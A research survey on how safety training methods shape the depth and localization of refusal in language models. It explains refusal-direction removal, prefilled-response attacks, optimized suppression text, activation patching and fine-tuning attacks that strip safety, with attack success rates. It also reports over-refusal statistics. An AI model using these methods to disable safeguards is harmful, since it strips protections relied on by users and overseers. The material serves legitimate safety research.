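# How the choice of safety training method changes the depth and localization of safety in language models

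## Safety training and the senses in which safety can be deep or localized

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers use safety training to teach most chat models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help building a bomb or breaking into a house. They can give the model examples of refusals, or pairs of better and worse answers. They can also interfere with the model's internal state during training so that it has to refuse under harder conditions, or put safety material into the text from which the model first learns language.

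Two models can refuse the same requests in an ordinary test and still differ in how easily they can be made to comply. Researchers describe this difference with words like "shallow", "deep", "localized" and "distributed", which they use in several senses.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model; a "7B" model has about seven billion. Its activations are the numbers it computes from each input, so they change with every prompt. Editing the weights changes the model itself, while editing activations changes only a single run.

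The computation goes through a stack of layers, about 30 of them in a model of 7 or 8 billion weights. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares it to an information highway. Each layer adds to the stream twice, first through an attention module and then through a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update for layer ℓ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

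$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here h is the residual stream. Each step only adds to it, so the stream at any layer equals the input's initial representation plus everything earlier components added. Researchers can therefore ask how much one component contributes to a refusal.

An attention module has several attention heads that work in parallel, each carrying information from some token positions to others. The MLP processes each position separately: it expands that position's vector into a much wider one, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back down. An MLP neuron is one entry of the wider vector. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) uses this definition.

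Many single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret, so researchers often look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed pattern across the whole activation vector, and each activation can contain more or less of it. A refusal direction controls whether the model refuses, and a refusal circuit is a small set of components that produces refusal.

### The stages of training

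Pretraining comes first and takes most of the time. The model learns to predict the next token over an enormous amount of text. This produces a base model, which continues text competently but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Developers call the later training of this base model post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage followed, with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, and then a shorter stage on long documents. For the 32-billion-weight model, these three stages took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

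Post-training usually has three parts:

- Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but applies it to example conversations. In the OLMo 2 training settings that *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists, only the assistant's tokens count towards the loss. A safety example is a harmful request followed by a refusal.
- Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and makes the better one more probable relative to the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) are two common versions.
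- Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers. A reward signal scores them, and training shifts the weights towards answers that score well. The reward may come from a model of human judgments or, for tasks such as mathematics, from a program that checks the result.

Developers apply training stages in different orders. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several open models through their released checkpoints. OLMo 2 7B went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 8B had reinforcement learning before DPO, followed by a final alignment stage, and one branch of OLMo 3 applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. We can therefore learn little about the effect of any single method by comparing two developers' finished models, because the data and the order of stages also differ.

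### Refusal, attack success and over-refusal

Refusals are highly formulaic in many models. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". One of Google's Gemma models began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable".

The usual measure of failure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. Testers may use plain requests, a jailbreak (a rewording or other manipulation designed to get past the refusal), or a prefilled response, where they supply the first tokens of the model's answer. The rate depends heavily on the test. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct of 2.4% on plain requests and 86.8% on prefilled responses.

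An attack success rate thus depends on the set of prompts, the attack and the judge (a person or a program) that decides what counts as harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons are invalid for this reason. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each estimates it accurately. For example, a rate based on the most harmful of many sampled answers to each prompt is not comparable to a rate based on single answers. Comparisons within one study that uses the same prompts and judge throughout are much more reliable.

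A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) therefore insist, in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, on also measuring over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. Models tend to over-refuse requests that look dangerous, such as "How to kill a python process", an ordinary programming question given as an example in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026). *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) names XSTest and OR-Bench as the tests built from such prompts.

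Safety training can greatly increase refusals of harmless prompts. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of ordinary and safety examples. Attack success on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests in plain and disguised forms, fell from 65.5% to 34.3%, but refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 6.0% to 59.6%.

### Five meanings of "deep"

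**Token depth** is how far into a response safety training still changes what the model will say. Qi and colleagues call safety alignment shallow when it mostly changes the first few output tokens, and deep when the model can recover after a harmful beginning. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of their test requests, but to only 2.1% when they started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". Training can therefore make a model look safe just by making such openings likely. The safety-trained models were still vulnerable to harmful openings, with attack success climbing from near zero to over 50% as Qi and colleagues supplied more tokens of a harmful answer.

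**Spread over layers** concerns depth in the network, which need not depend on the length of the response. Zong and colleagues copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training and counted how many refusals transferred. Copying MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying attention weights. When the researchers added MLP weights in blocks of four layers, each time choosing the block that increased refusals most, they chose layers 8–11 first in all six searches, in models with 28 and 32 layers. Each main test used at most 30 harmful prompts, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact ratios.

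Nguyen and colleagues swapped activations instead of weights in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, and found the strongest effects on refusal in late layers. The two results need not conflict, because weights in the middle of the network may begin a computation that later layers turn into a refusal. If so, where safety appears to be located depends on which part of the process an experiment disturbs.

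Safety is **spread over many directions or components** when the behavior depends on many directions, neurons, heads or weights, and the fewer it depends on, the more localized it is. Published counts vary widely with the unit counted. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study that traced safety in Llama models to 50 attention heads, another in which as few as 5% of neurons accounted for over 90% of the causal effect, and a third in which a single neuron was enough to bypass refusal. These results show that a small set of components can control the behavior, but not that the set is the whole mechanism. Barez and colleagues likewise argue that a refusal direction that reliably steers the model may be only one of several representations of refusal.

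**Redundancy** means that a model has several mechanisms and that each suffices when the others are gone. A model can have many refusal directions without redundancy. Coalson and Hong (2026) demonstrated this in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* by training two versions of Llama-3-8B over ten rounds, identifying one refusal direction in each round. In both versions, adding any one of five of the ten directions to the activations on harmless prompts reduced the share of prompts the model answered to below 80%, so each version had several directions that could cause refusals. Removing all ten from the activations, a test called direction removal, raised attack success from 0% to 1% in the version trained for redundancy and from 0% to 97% in the other. The test covers only the ten directions identified during training.

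**Early acquisition** means that safety enters during pretraining, while the model is still forming its general picture of language, rather than only in post-training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether safety learned earlier is deeper. They pretrained models of 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and varied when the safety data began. When it began earlier, a simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text more cleanly in the model's activations. But under ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those whose safety data began after 20% or 60% of pretraining, not at the start. Starting earlier also meant more safety data in total, which complicates the comparison, though safety did not rise steadily with the amount.

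A model's safety can be deep in one of these senses and shallow in another. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Attack success on prefilled responses fell from 86.8% to 3.0%, so safety now extended well into the response. But when the researchers removed one refusal direction, attack success was 77.7%. They trained another version to refuse with parts of that direction missing, without showing it the harmful beginnings. Attack success on this version was 0.0% after direction removal but 83.7% on prefilled responses. The two tests therefore rank the models in opposite orders.

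### Training method and cost

This raises the question of which training methods make safety harder to isolate inside a model, and what trade-offs they involve. Nguyen and colleagues tested the first part almost directly by training each of three base models separately with plain supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning about safety, and ORPO. The methods produced different refusal circuits. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, one attention head had the dominant effect after plain fine-tuning, while after ORPO the effect was spread across MLPs. The training data matched closely but not perfectly, since ORPO needs pairs of answers and had 11,179 prompts, against 20,000 for the other two methods. None of the methods produced safety that was at once spread out, separable from general capability, and correctable through small edits.

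This report distinguishes the drawbacks of training safety into a model from those of removing it. Safety training can reduce the model's capability or make it refuse more harmless requests. Removing safety takes effort and can also reduce capability.

Most experiments on these questions use open models with 1 to 14 billion weights, because researchers need access to the internals and must train many variants. The most capable commercial systems are closed to this kind of study, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold at larger scales.

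## How depth and diffuseness are measured

Researchers measure token depth by comparing a model's next-token predictions before and after safety training. To measure localization and redundancy, they alter the network, for instance by removing a direction or switching off some neurons, and check whether the model still refuses. They also train the model a little further and see how soon its safety fails.

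### The refusal direction and its two causal tests

Most work on refusal directions builds on Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, on harmful and harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream. The difference-in-means direction is the average activation on the harmful prompts minus the average on the harmless ones:

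$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} h(x)$$

H is the set of harmful prompts, S is the set of harmless ones, and h(x) is the residual stream at one layer and token position. Each combination of layer and position gives a different candidate. The researchers tested them on held-out prompts and kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing the model's other behavior least.

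A direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts without affecting what the model does, so two causal tests follow. One adds the direction to the activations on harmless prompts. The other removes it from the activations on harmful prompts:

$$\text{adding: } h' = h + r \qquad\qquad \text{removing: } h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r^\top h)$$

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1. If r̂ is (1, 0), for example, removal turns the activation (3, 2) into (0, 2). The tests measure how many harmless requests the model refuses when the direction is added, and how many harmful ones it answers when the direction is removed. In each of the 13 models, a single direction produced both effects. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

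Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same two operations but treats the results only as evidence that a direction is relevant to refusal, not as proof that refusal passes through it. One reason for caution is that removing the direction may affect more than refusal. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that the altered activation may not be meaningful to the model, and one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense after removal. Since nonsense is also not a refusal, testers need to check that the model's answers are coherent and harmful.

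The system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) can also affect the result. When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from Llama-2 7B, attacks succeeded 22.6% of the time with the model's default system prompt and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, the rates were 79.2% and 74.8%. A low success rate after removal therefore does not necessarily mean that training has spread safety through the network.

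### What an estimated direction depends on

Studies can compute a model's "refusal direction" in different ways and get different vectors. Arditi and colleagues sorted their prompts by whether the request was harmful. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) sorts them by whether the model refused, so a harmful request that the model answers moves to the other group in the subtraction. The token position also varies between models in that study, which uses the last token of the prompt for Qwen3-8B and the fifth from last for Llama-3.1-8B.

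It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and allow that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. The difference matters because a model can represent harm and still comply. According to *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), safety features in the middle layers stay substantially active even when an attack has bypassed refusal. A classifier trained on those activations could recognize a request as harmful while the model was answering it. Similarly, in Sam and colleagues' pretraining experiment, the models whose activations separated safe from harmful text most cleanly were not the safest.

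### Searching for directions with gradients

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, search for directions by their effects instead of averaging activations. They start with a random vector r, leave the model's weights fixed, and adjust r by gradient descent to reduce a combined loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{remove}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{add}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

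The first term is small when removing r makes the model answer harmful requests. The second is small when adding r makes the model refuse harmless requests. The third is small when removing r leaves the model's answers to harmless requests unchanged. The weights λ set how much each term counts.

This search often gives a more precise direction. Removing the difference-in-means direction from Gemma 2 2B lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 55.8 to 47.8. Removing the optimized direction lowered it only to 51.4. Across the seven models tested, the optimized directions reduced this drop by 40% on average. A poor estimate of the direction can therefore make safety and capability look more entangled than they are.

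A search for any vector that controls refusal may also find one that the model never uses on real prompts. To check this for one direction, Wollschläger and colleagues optimized text that would suppress it when appended to harmful requests. The text suppressed the direction, and the model complied 36% of the time, about as often as when they removed the direction itself. So a prompt alone could influence at least that direction.

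### Counting independent directions

Researchers usually start by requiring the directions to be at right angles. If r and v are at right angles, removing v from an activation leaves its component along r unchanged at that layer. But later layers apply nonlinear functions, which can mix the two. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction, and removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

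They therefore define a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way, unchanged at every layer. They found several refusal directions that came close to this condition, though each new one tended to control refusal less well than the last. They also found regions of refusal directions called concept cones, discussed in a later section.

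The number of directions found depends on how strict the condition for counting a new one is and on when the search stops. In their redundancy training, Coalson and Hong required only that each new direction not be an almost exact combination of the earlier ones. Five of their ten directions were almost absent from the model's activations on every prompt, harmful or harmless. Their count of ten therefore does not measure the same thing as the handful counted by Wollschläger and colleagues.

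### Distributed does not mean redundant

The number of directions that affect refusal is a poor measure of redundancy, as a toy example shows. Suppose a harmful request has a projection of 1 on each of three directions. Model A refuses when the projections sum to more than 2, and Model B refuses when any one of them exceeds 0.5. Removing a direction sets its projection to 0, so removing any one direction stops Model A from refusing, but Model B refuses until all three are removed.

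| Directions removed | Remaining projections | Model A (sum above 2) | Model B (any above 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1) | refuses | refuses |
| 1 | (0, 1, 1) | complies | refuses |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | complies | refuses |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | complies | complies |

Refusal is distributed over three directions in both models, but only Model B is redundant. With no directions removed, the two behave identically.

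The adding test may not distinguish them either. If a harmless request gives (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) in Model A, the sum is 1.8 and the model answers. Adding 1 along any single direction raises the sum to 2.8, and the model refuses. Each direction can therefore cause refusal on its own, even though the model still fails when any one is removed.

The test for redundancy is therefore to remove increasing numbers of directions together and plot the attack success rate against the number removed. The curve stays near zero until few or no working mechanisms remain if refusal is redundant, but starts rising early if refusal is distributed without redundancy. Real curves are smoother than the values in the table because some requests exceed the threshold by more than others.

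Coalson and Hong's two versions of Llama-3-8B show both shapes. The curve stayed almost flat for the version trained for redundancy, ending at 1%, and rose steadily for the other, which was trained with only the latest direction removed each time. Wollschläger and colleagues plotted a similar curve for the ordinary chat model Gemma 2 2B. Attack success rose with each independent direction they removed and passed the level for the difference-in-means direction once four were removed. The directions appear to contribute separately to refusal in that model, but the early rise suggests that they do not fully compensate when others are removed.

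The curve also depends on which directions the tester removes. Suppose that in Model B every harmful request has projections (1, 1, 1) and every harmless one has (0, 0, 0). The difference-in-means direction then points along (1, 1, 1), and removing it alone sets all three projections to zero. Model B stops refusing after one removal, although it has three mechanisms that are each sufficient for refusal. A sudden collapse can therefore occur when a model has only one mechanism or when it has several that always activate together.

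A flat curve can mislead in the opposite way, because the tester may have missed a direction that matters. Coalson and Hong searched for new directions in their redundantly trained Llama-3-8B after training. Removing a newly estimated difference-in-means direction gave an attack success rate of 0.0%, but removing a single newly optimized direction gave 17.0%. That is far below the original model's 93.0%, but well above the 1% that their curve suggests.

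### Divergence at each token

Token depth needs a measure that follows the response as it unfolds. Researchers take a prompt x and a fixed response y, and at each position t they compare the next-token probabilities of the safety-trained model with those of the base model:

$$D_t = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) = \sum_{v} p_{\text{tuned}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

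Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are the same. Suppose there were only two possible next tokens, one that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer. If safety training raised the probability of the refusal token from 10% to 90%, the divergence would be about 1.76. If the models before and after training both gave that token a 10% probability twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the divergence there would be zero, because training had changed nothing at that point. Qi and colleagues based their description of safety training as shallow on this measure.

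The curve of D against t depends on the response the researchers supply, since a model may differ from its base on harmful answers but not on refusals. The curve also reflects changes unrelated to safety, such as a new tone or layout. And the measure needs a base model without safety training. If developers put safety data into pretraining, the base model may already behave safely, so a small divergence would not show that safety is shallow.

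Coalson and Hong use a similar formula as a training penalty on harmless prompts to keep the retrained model close to the original. They put the original model's distribution first in the formula. KL divergence is not symmetric, so values from studies that use different orders are not directly comparable.

### Activation patching and the size of a circuit

Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations on one prompt with its activations on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two versions. To study refusal, the researcher pairs a harmful request that the model refuses with a similar harmless one that it answers.

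- **Noising** copies activations from the harmless run into the harmful one. If the model stops refusing, the patched component was necessary for refusal.
- **Denoising** copies activations from the harmful run into the harmless one. If the model starts refusing, the patched component was sufficient.

Researchers often scale the result so that 0 means no effect and 1 means the patch carries over the whole difference between the two runs. A negative value means the component works against refusal. The size of the circuit is the number of components with effects above some cutoff.

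Noising and denoising can give opposite results. If refusal depends on two components together, noising either one stops it, while denoising only one has no effect. If either component is enough, denoising either one restores refusal, while noising them one at a time has no effect. A researcher who uses only noising could therefore overlook the redundancy that makes a model robust.

Backup components make this worse. Some attention heads normally contribute little but take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one estimate that such backups compensate for about 70% of the lost effect, so the researcher sees only about 30%. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), which scaled down the output of individual attention heads in reasoning models, lists this self-repair as a limitation of its method.

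Patching also reveals only what differs between the two prompts. If the harmful request is about explosives and the harmless one is about baking, some of the components found may respond to the topic rather than the harm. A circuit that passes the test also may not be the smallest or the only one that does.

Nguyen and colleagues used 256 prompt pairs. They first estimated the effects of many components with a faster approximation, then measured the effects of MLPs and the five highest-ranked attention heads exactly. This shortlist partly determines how large the circuit can appear. When they resampled the prompts, the correlation between component rankings ranged from 0.39 for Gemma-2-9B after ORPO to 0.93 for the same base model after fine-tuning on safety reasoning. The much less stable ranking after ORPO limits detailed comparisons between the two circuits, although the effects of the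 top-ranked components stayed clearly different from zero.

### The share of neurons or weights that matter

Counts of "safety neurons" begin with a score for each neuron. *SafeSeek* (2026) gives the formula from *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, which compares the neuron's activation a in the safety-trained model and in the base model, averaged over harmful prompts:

$$S(n) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in H}\,\big|a_n^{\text{tuned}}(x) - a_n^{\text{base}}(x)\big|$$

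A high score means that a neuron's activity changed, but the change may not cause refusal. Researchers therefore switch off or replace the highest-scoring neurons to find the smallest share that changes the model's behavior.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) says earlier studies agree that safety relies on less than 1% of parameters. But some of those studies place these parameters mainly in MLP layers and others in attention. If the studies are finding different weights, their agreement on the share is weak evidence for a single safety mechanism. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) checks this more directly by applying one method to several datasets and measuring how much the resulting "safety regions" overlap. It repeats the comparison after excluding weights that also matter for general ability.

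The share alone also doesn't show how much general ability a model loses when its safety is removed. Coalson and Hong switched off increasing numbers of neurons and plotted attack success against accuracy on general tests. Three of the four original models reached at least 85% attack success with an accuracy drop of less than 8%. After training for redundancy, accuracy dropped about 19% before attack success first passed 85%. However, the researchers identified refusals in this test by how the response began, so nonsense from damaged models could have counted as attack success, and the real gap in safety may differ.

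### Further fine-tuning

Another measure is how much additional training a model's safety can withstand. The researcher chooses a dataset and a training method, then records how many steps it takes for safety to fail, or how far safety has fallen after a fixed number of steps. The test can be run without a theory of where safety is stored, but it therefore cannot distinguish safety that depends on one fragile direction from safety that depends on many directions that training weakens together.

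*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used fine-tuning to test versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to lose hazardous knowledge of biology (unlearning). For every method that preserved general ability, fine-tuning could restore more than 30 percentage points of accuracy on the biology questions within 16 steps. One method, TAR, was much more resistant, and only one of nine fine-tuning attempts raised accuracy by more than 10 points. But TAR had also lowered the model's conversation score from 0.78 to 0.12, which left it hardly usable. Resistance to fine-tuning is therefore hard to interpret without also measuring how much general ability the model lost in training.

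These step counts do not carry over directly between unlearning and refusal because the two have different goals. Enough additional training could probably make any open model comply with harmful requests, so comparing step counts is informative only when the models are trained with the same data and settings.

### Scoring refusals and harmful answers

Nearly all these measures depend on judging whether the model refused. The simplest method searches the answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry". It misses safe answers that are not refusals, such as a reply that points a distressed person to a helpline, and it counts nonsense as compliance. Arditi and colleagues therefore gave each answer two scores, one for refusal phrases and one from a separate model trained to detect harmful content.

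*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) computes a refusal score from the probabilities of the first token alone, using a separate list of typical refusal openings for each language. This score is fast to compute, but it cannot detect when a model begins to comply and then stops, which is the behavior that training for greater token depth aims to produce.

Automated judges vary widely in quality. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared several judges with two human annotators on ten prompts answered by 20 systems. ("Abliteration" is an informal name for removing refusal directions.) The humans agreed on 195 of 200 answers. Correlations with the human labels were about 0.98 for ChatGPT-5, 0.79 for the open model GLM-4, and 0.75 for a phrase search. The phrase search counted standard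 disclaimers in helpful answers as refusals, while smaller open models often missed indirect refusals. The small number of prompts limits these results, and the correlations compare totals for each system, so mistakes on individual answers could cancel out.

Even with a fixed scoring rule, results can change between runs. Nguyen and colleagues ran one Gemma checkpoint twice with the same software and hardware, and its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts (7%) changed from refusal to compliance. A difference of a few percentage points between two training methods may therefore be noise.

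### Whether the measures agree

Che and colleagues made the broadest comparison of robustness tests, applying 11 attacks to 65 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Five attacks changed the prompt, and six altered the activations or weights. Three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in attack success, so the tests overlap a great deal. Fine-tuning was at least as effective as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, so it gives a useful, cautious estimate of how a model would fare against untried prompts. However, most of the models were checkpoints from eight training runs, so they were not independent.

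The evidence for refusal is thinner. Three factors explained 96% of the variation across nine versions of the same model, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Nine models can vary along at most eight factors, so a high figure is less surprising. In this group, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between attacks on the model's internals and single-turn prompt attacks, though the attacks on internals did correlate well with a multi-turn attack. They did not compare direction counts, circuit sizes or per-token divergence.

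Some measures agree partly because one is used to define the other. The count of 50 heads that Nguyen and colleagues cite comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025), which ranks heads by how strongly their outputs point along the refusal direction, so any error in the direction carries over to the ranking. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also selects heads by their alignment with a refusal direction. Switching off the top five heads reduced activation along that direction more than switching off random heads did, but according to the study, this does not establish a complete causal circuit.

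The same models can rank differently on different tests. Coalson and Hong compared five training methods on Llama-3-8B. One was latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand disturbances to its activations. It did worst when the difference-in-means direction was removed, with an attack success rate of 51.5%, against 16.0% for Xie and colleagues' method. When an optimized direction was removed, Xie and colleagues' method did worst, at 37.5%, against 23.5% for latent adversarial training. Coalson and Hong's own method did well on both tests, at 0.0% and 17.0%, but its attack success rate on prefilled responses was between 83.5% and 87.5%.

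Knowing where a behavior is located may not show where to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested this for factual knowledge by using a form of activation patching to find the layers that mattered most for recalling a fact, then editing the fact at various layers. Once the choice of edited layer was accounted for, the patching results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success.

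## What standard refusal and preference tuning change inside a model

The standard ways to make a chat model refuse are preference tuning and supervised fine-tuning on refusals. Both score only the model's text output, so any internal change that produces the right text can satisfy the training objective. In the models researchers have examined, these methods change the weights only slightly and leave most of what the model learned in pretraining intact.

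### The refusal and preference losses

Supervised fine-tuning on refusals minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is a harmful request, y is a written refusal, and π is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to each token. A refusal token with a probability of 10% adds 2.30 to the loss, while one with a probability of 99% adds 0.01, so further examples barely change the model once it reliably produces the refusal. The loss doesn't include a harmful answer for the model to avoid or a term that keeps the model close to its earlier state.

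DPO has both. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, give a loss equivalent to this one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

- y⁺ is the better response, such as a refusal, and y⁻ is the worse one, such as a harmful answer.
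- π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Each log ratio therefore measures how much more or less probable training has made a response.
- m is the margin, the difference between the two log ratios multiplied by a constant β.
- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Differentiating the loss shows how strongly each pair affects the weights:

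$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big]$$

A step along the bracketed term makes the better response more probable and the worse one less probable, and σ(−m) scales that step. At the start of training the model is identical to the reference, so the margin m is 0 and σ(−m) is 0.5 for every pair. It falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and to about 0.018 at a margin of 4, so a pair with a margin of 4 still affects training, but with less than a twentieth of its original influence.

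The margin depends on the total probability of each response, so a model can gain much of it by changing the probabilities of a few tokens. This may help explain why safety training mostly affects the start of a response. The loss also doesn't measure whether the model still has the knowledge behind a harmful answer, so making that answer unlikely is enough.

### Small changes to the weights

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what DPO does to knowledge already in the model. They trained GPT-2 Medium, an old model with 355 million weights, to produce less toxic text (fewer insults and obscenities, for example). This is a simpler task than refusing harmful requests.

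Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. The researchers identified the 128 neurons whose vectors aligned most closely with a direction for toxicity. They then ran DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences, stopping after about 6,000 pairs. The average toxicity score on difficult prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

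DPO bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it. It hardly changed the toxic neurons' weights, and every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. However, small changes in earlier layers shifted the residual stream away from the patterns that activate the toxic neurons. To check this explanation, Lee and colleagues made seven of these neurons easier to activate. Toxicity returned to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

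Yang and colleagues agree that the weights barely change but dispute how much the toxic neurons matter. They repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Medium and three newer models with up to 8 billion weights. In each model before DPO, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activations. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The rest came from slight shifts across all the MLP neurons, 52–58% of which moved away from toxicity and the others towards it.

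When Yang and colleagues transferred the activations of four groups of neurons that had moved away from toxicity, they reproduced at least 85% of the effect in every model. That is less surprising than it may seem, because they had chosen these neurons for moving in the right direction. But the experiment does show that a small change in the weights need not be a localized one. DPO changed each weight very little and still shifted activations throughout the network. (A cosine similarity near 1 does not show how many weights stayed exactly the same, which is the separate question of update sparsity.)

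Lee and colleagues suggest that the changes are small and spread out because preference tuning penalizes departures from the reference model. They did not test this by training without the penalty.

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied how such a small change can affect harmful requests and leave others alone. They used an artificial language in which each input combines a task with an object. Harm depends on the combination, so "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but harmful with "bomb". They trained small transformers on this language and then applied supervised safety fine-tuning, DPO or unlearning. Their version of unlearning raises the probability of the safe response and lowers that of the harmful one, without using a reference model. The correct response to a harmful input was a single empty token, which stood in for a refusal.

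The researchers then subtracted the MLP weights before safety training from those after it. This difference had almost no effect on safe inputs and a much larger effect on harmful ones. Its outputs pointed mostly in directions that the original weights did not produce. Safety training had in effect added a small extra computation that responds to harmful inputs. As a result, activations for harmful and safe inputs formed separate clusters, which were further apart after DPO and unlearning than after supervised fine-tuning.

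Successful jailbreaks barely triggered this extra computation because their activations resembled those of safe inputs. The most effective type of jailbreak worked 97.2% of the time against one DPO model.

Jain and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. For these models, though, they compared the pretrained version with the finished chat version, so the difference includes the effects of all post-training. The evidence that safety training itself causes the pattern comes mainly from their experiments with the artificial language.

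### One direction after either kind of training

Safety training can concentrate control of refusal in a single direction inside a model. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models and found such a direction both in Llama and Gemma models aligned with preference optimization and in Qwen and Yi models aligned with fine-tuning. Preference optimization therefore had not protected those models from removal of this direction.

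Removing the direction had little effect on most general abilities. Arditi and colleagues report these changes, in percentage points, for the largest model in each family:

| Model | MMLU (general knowledge) | ARC (science) | GSM8K (arithmetic) | TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
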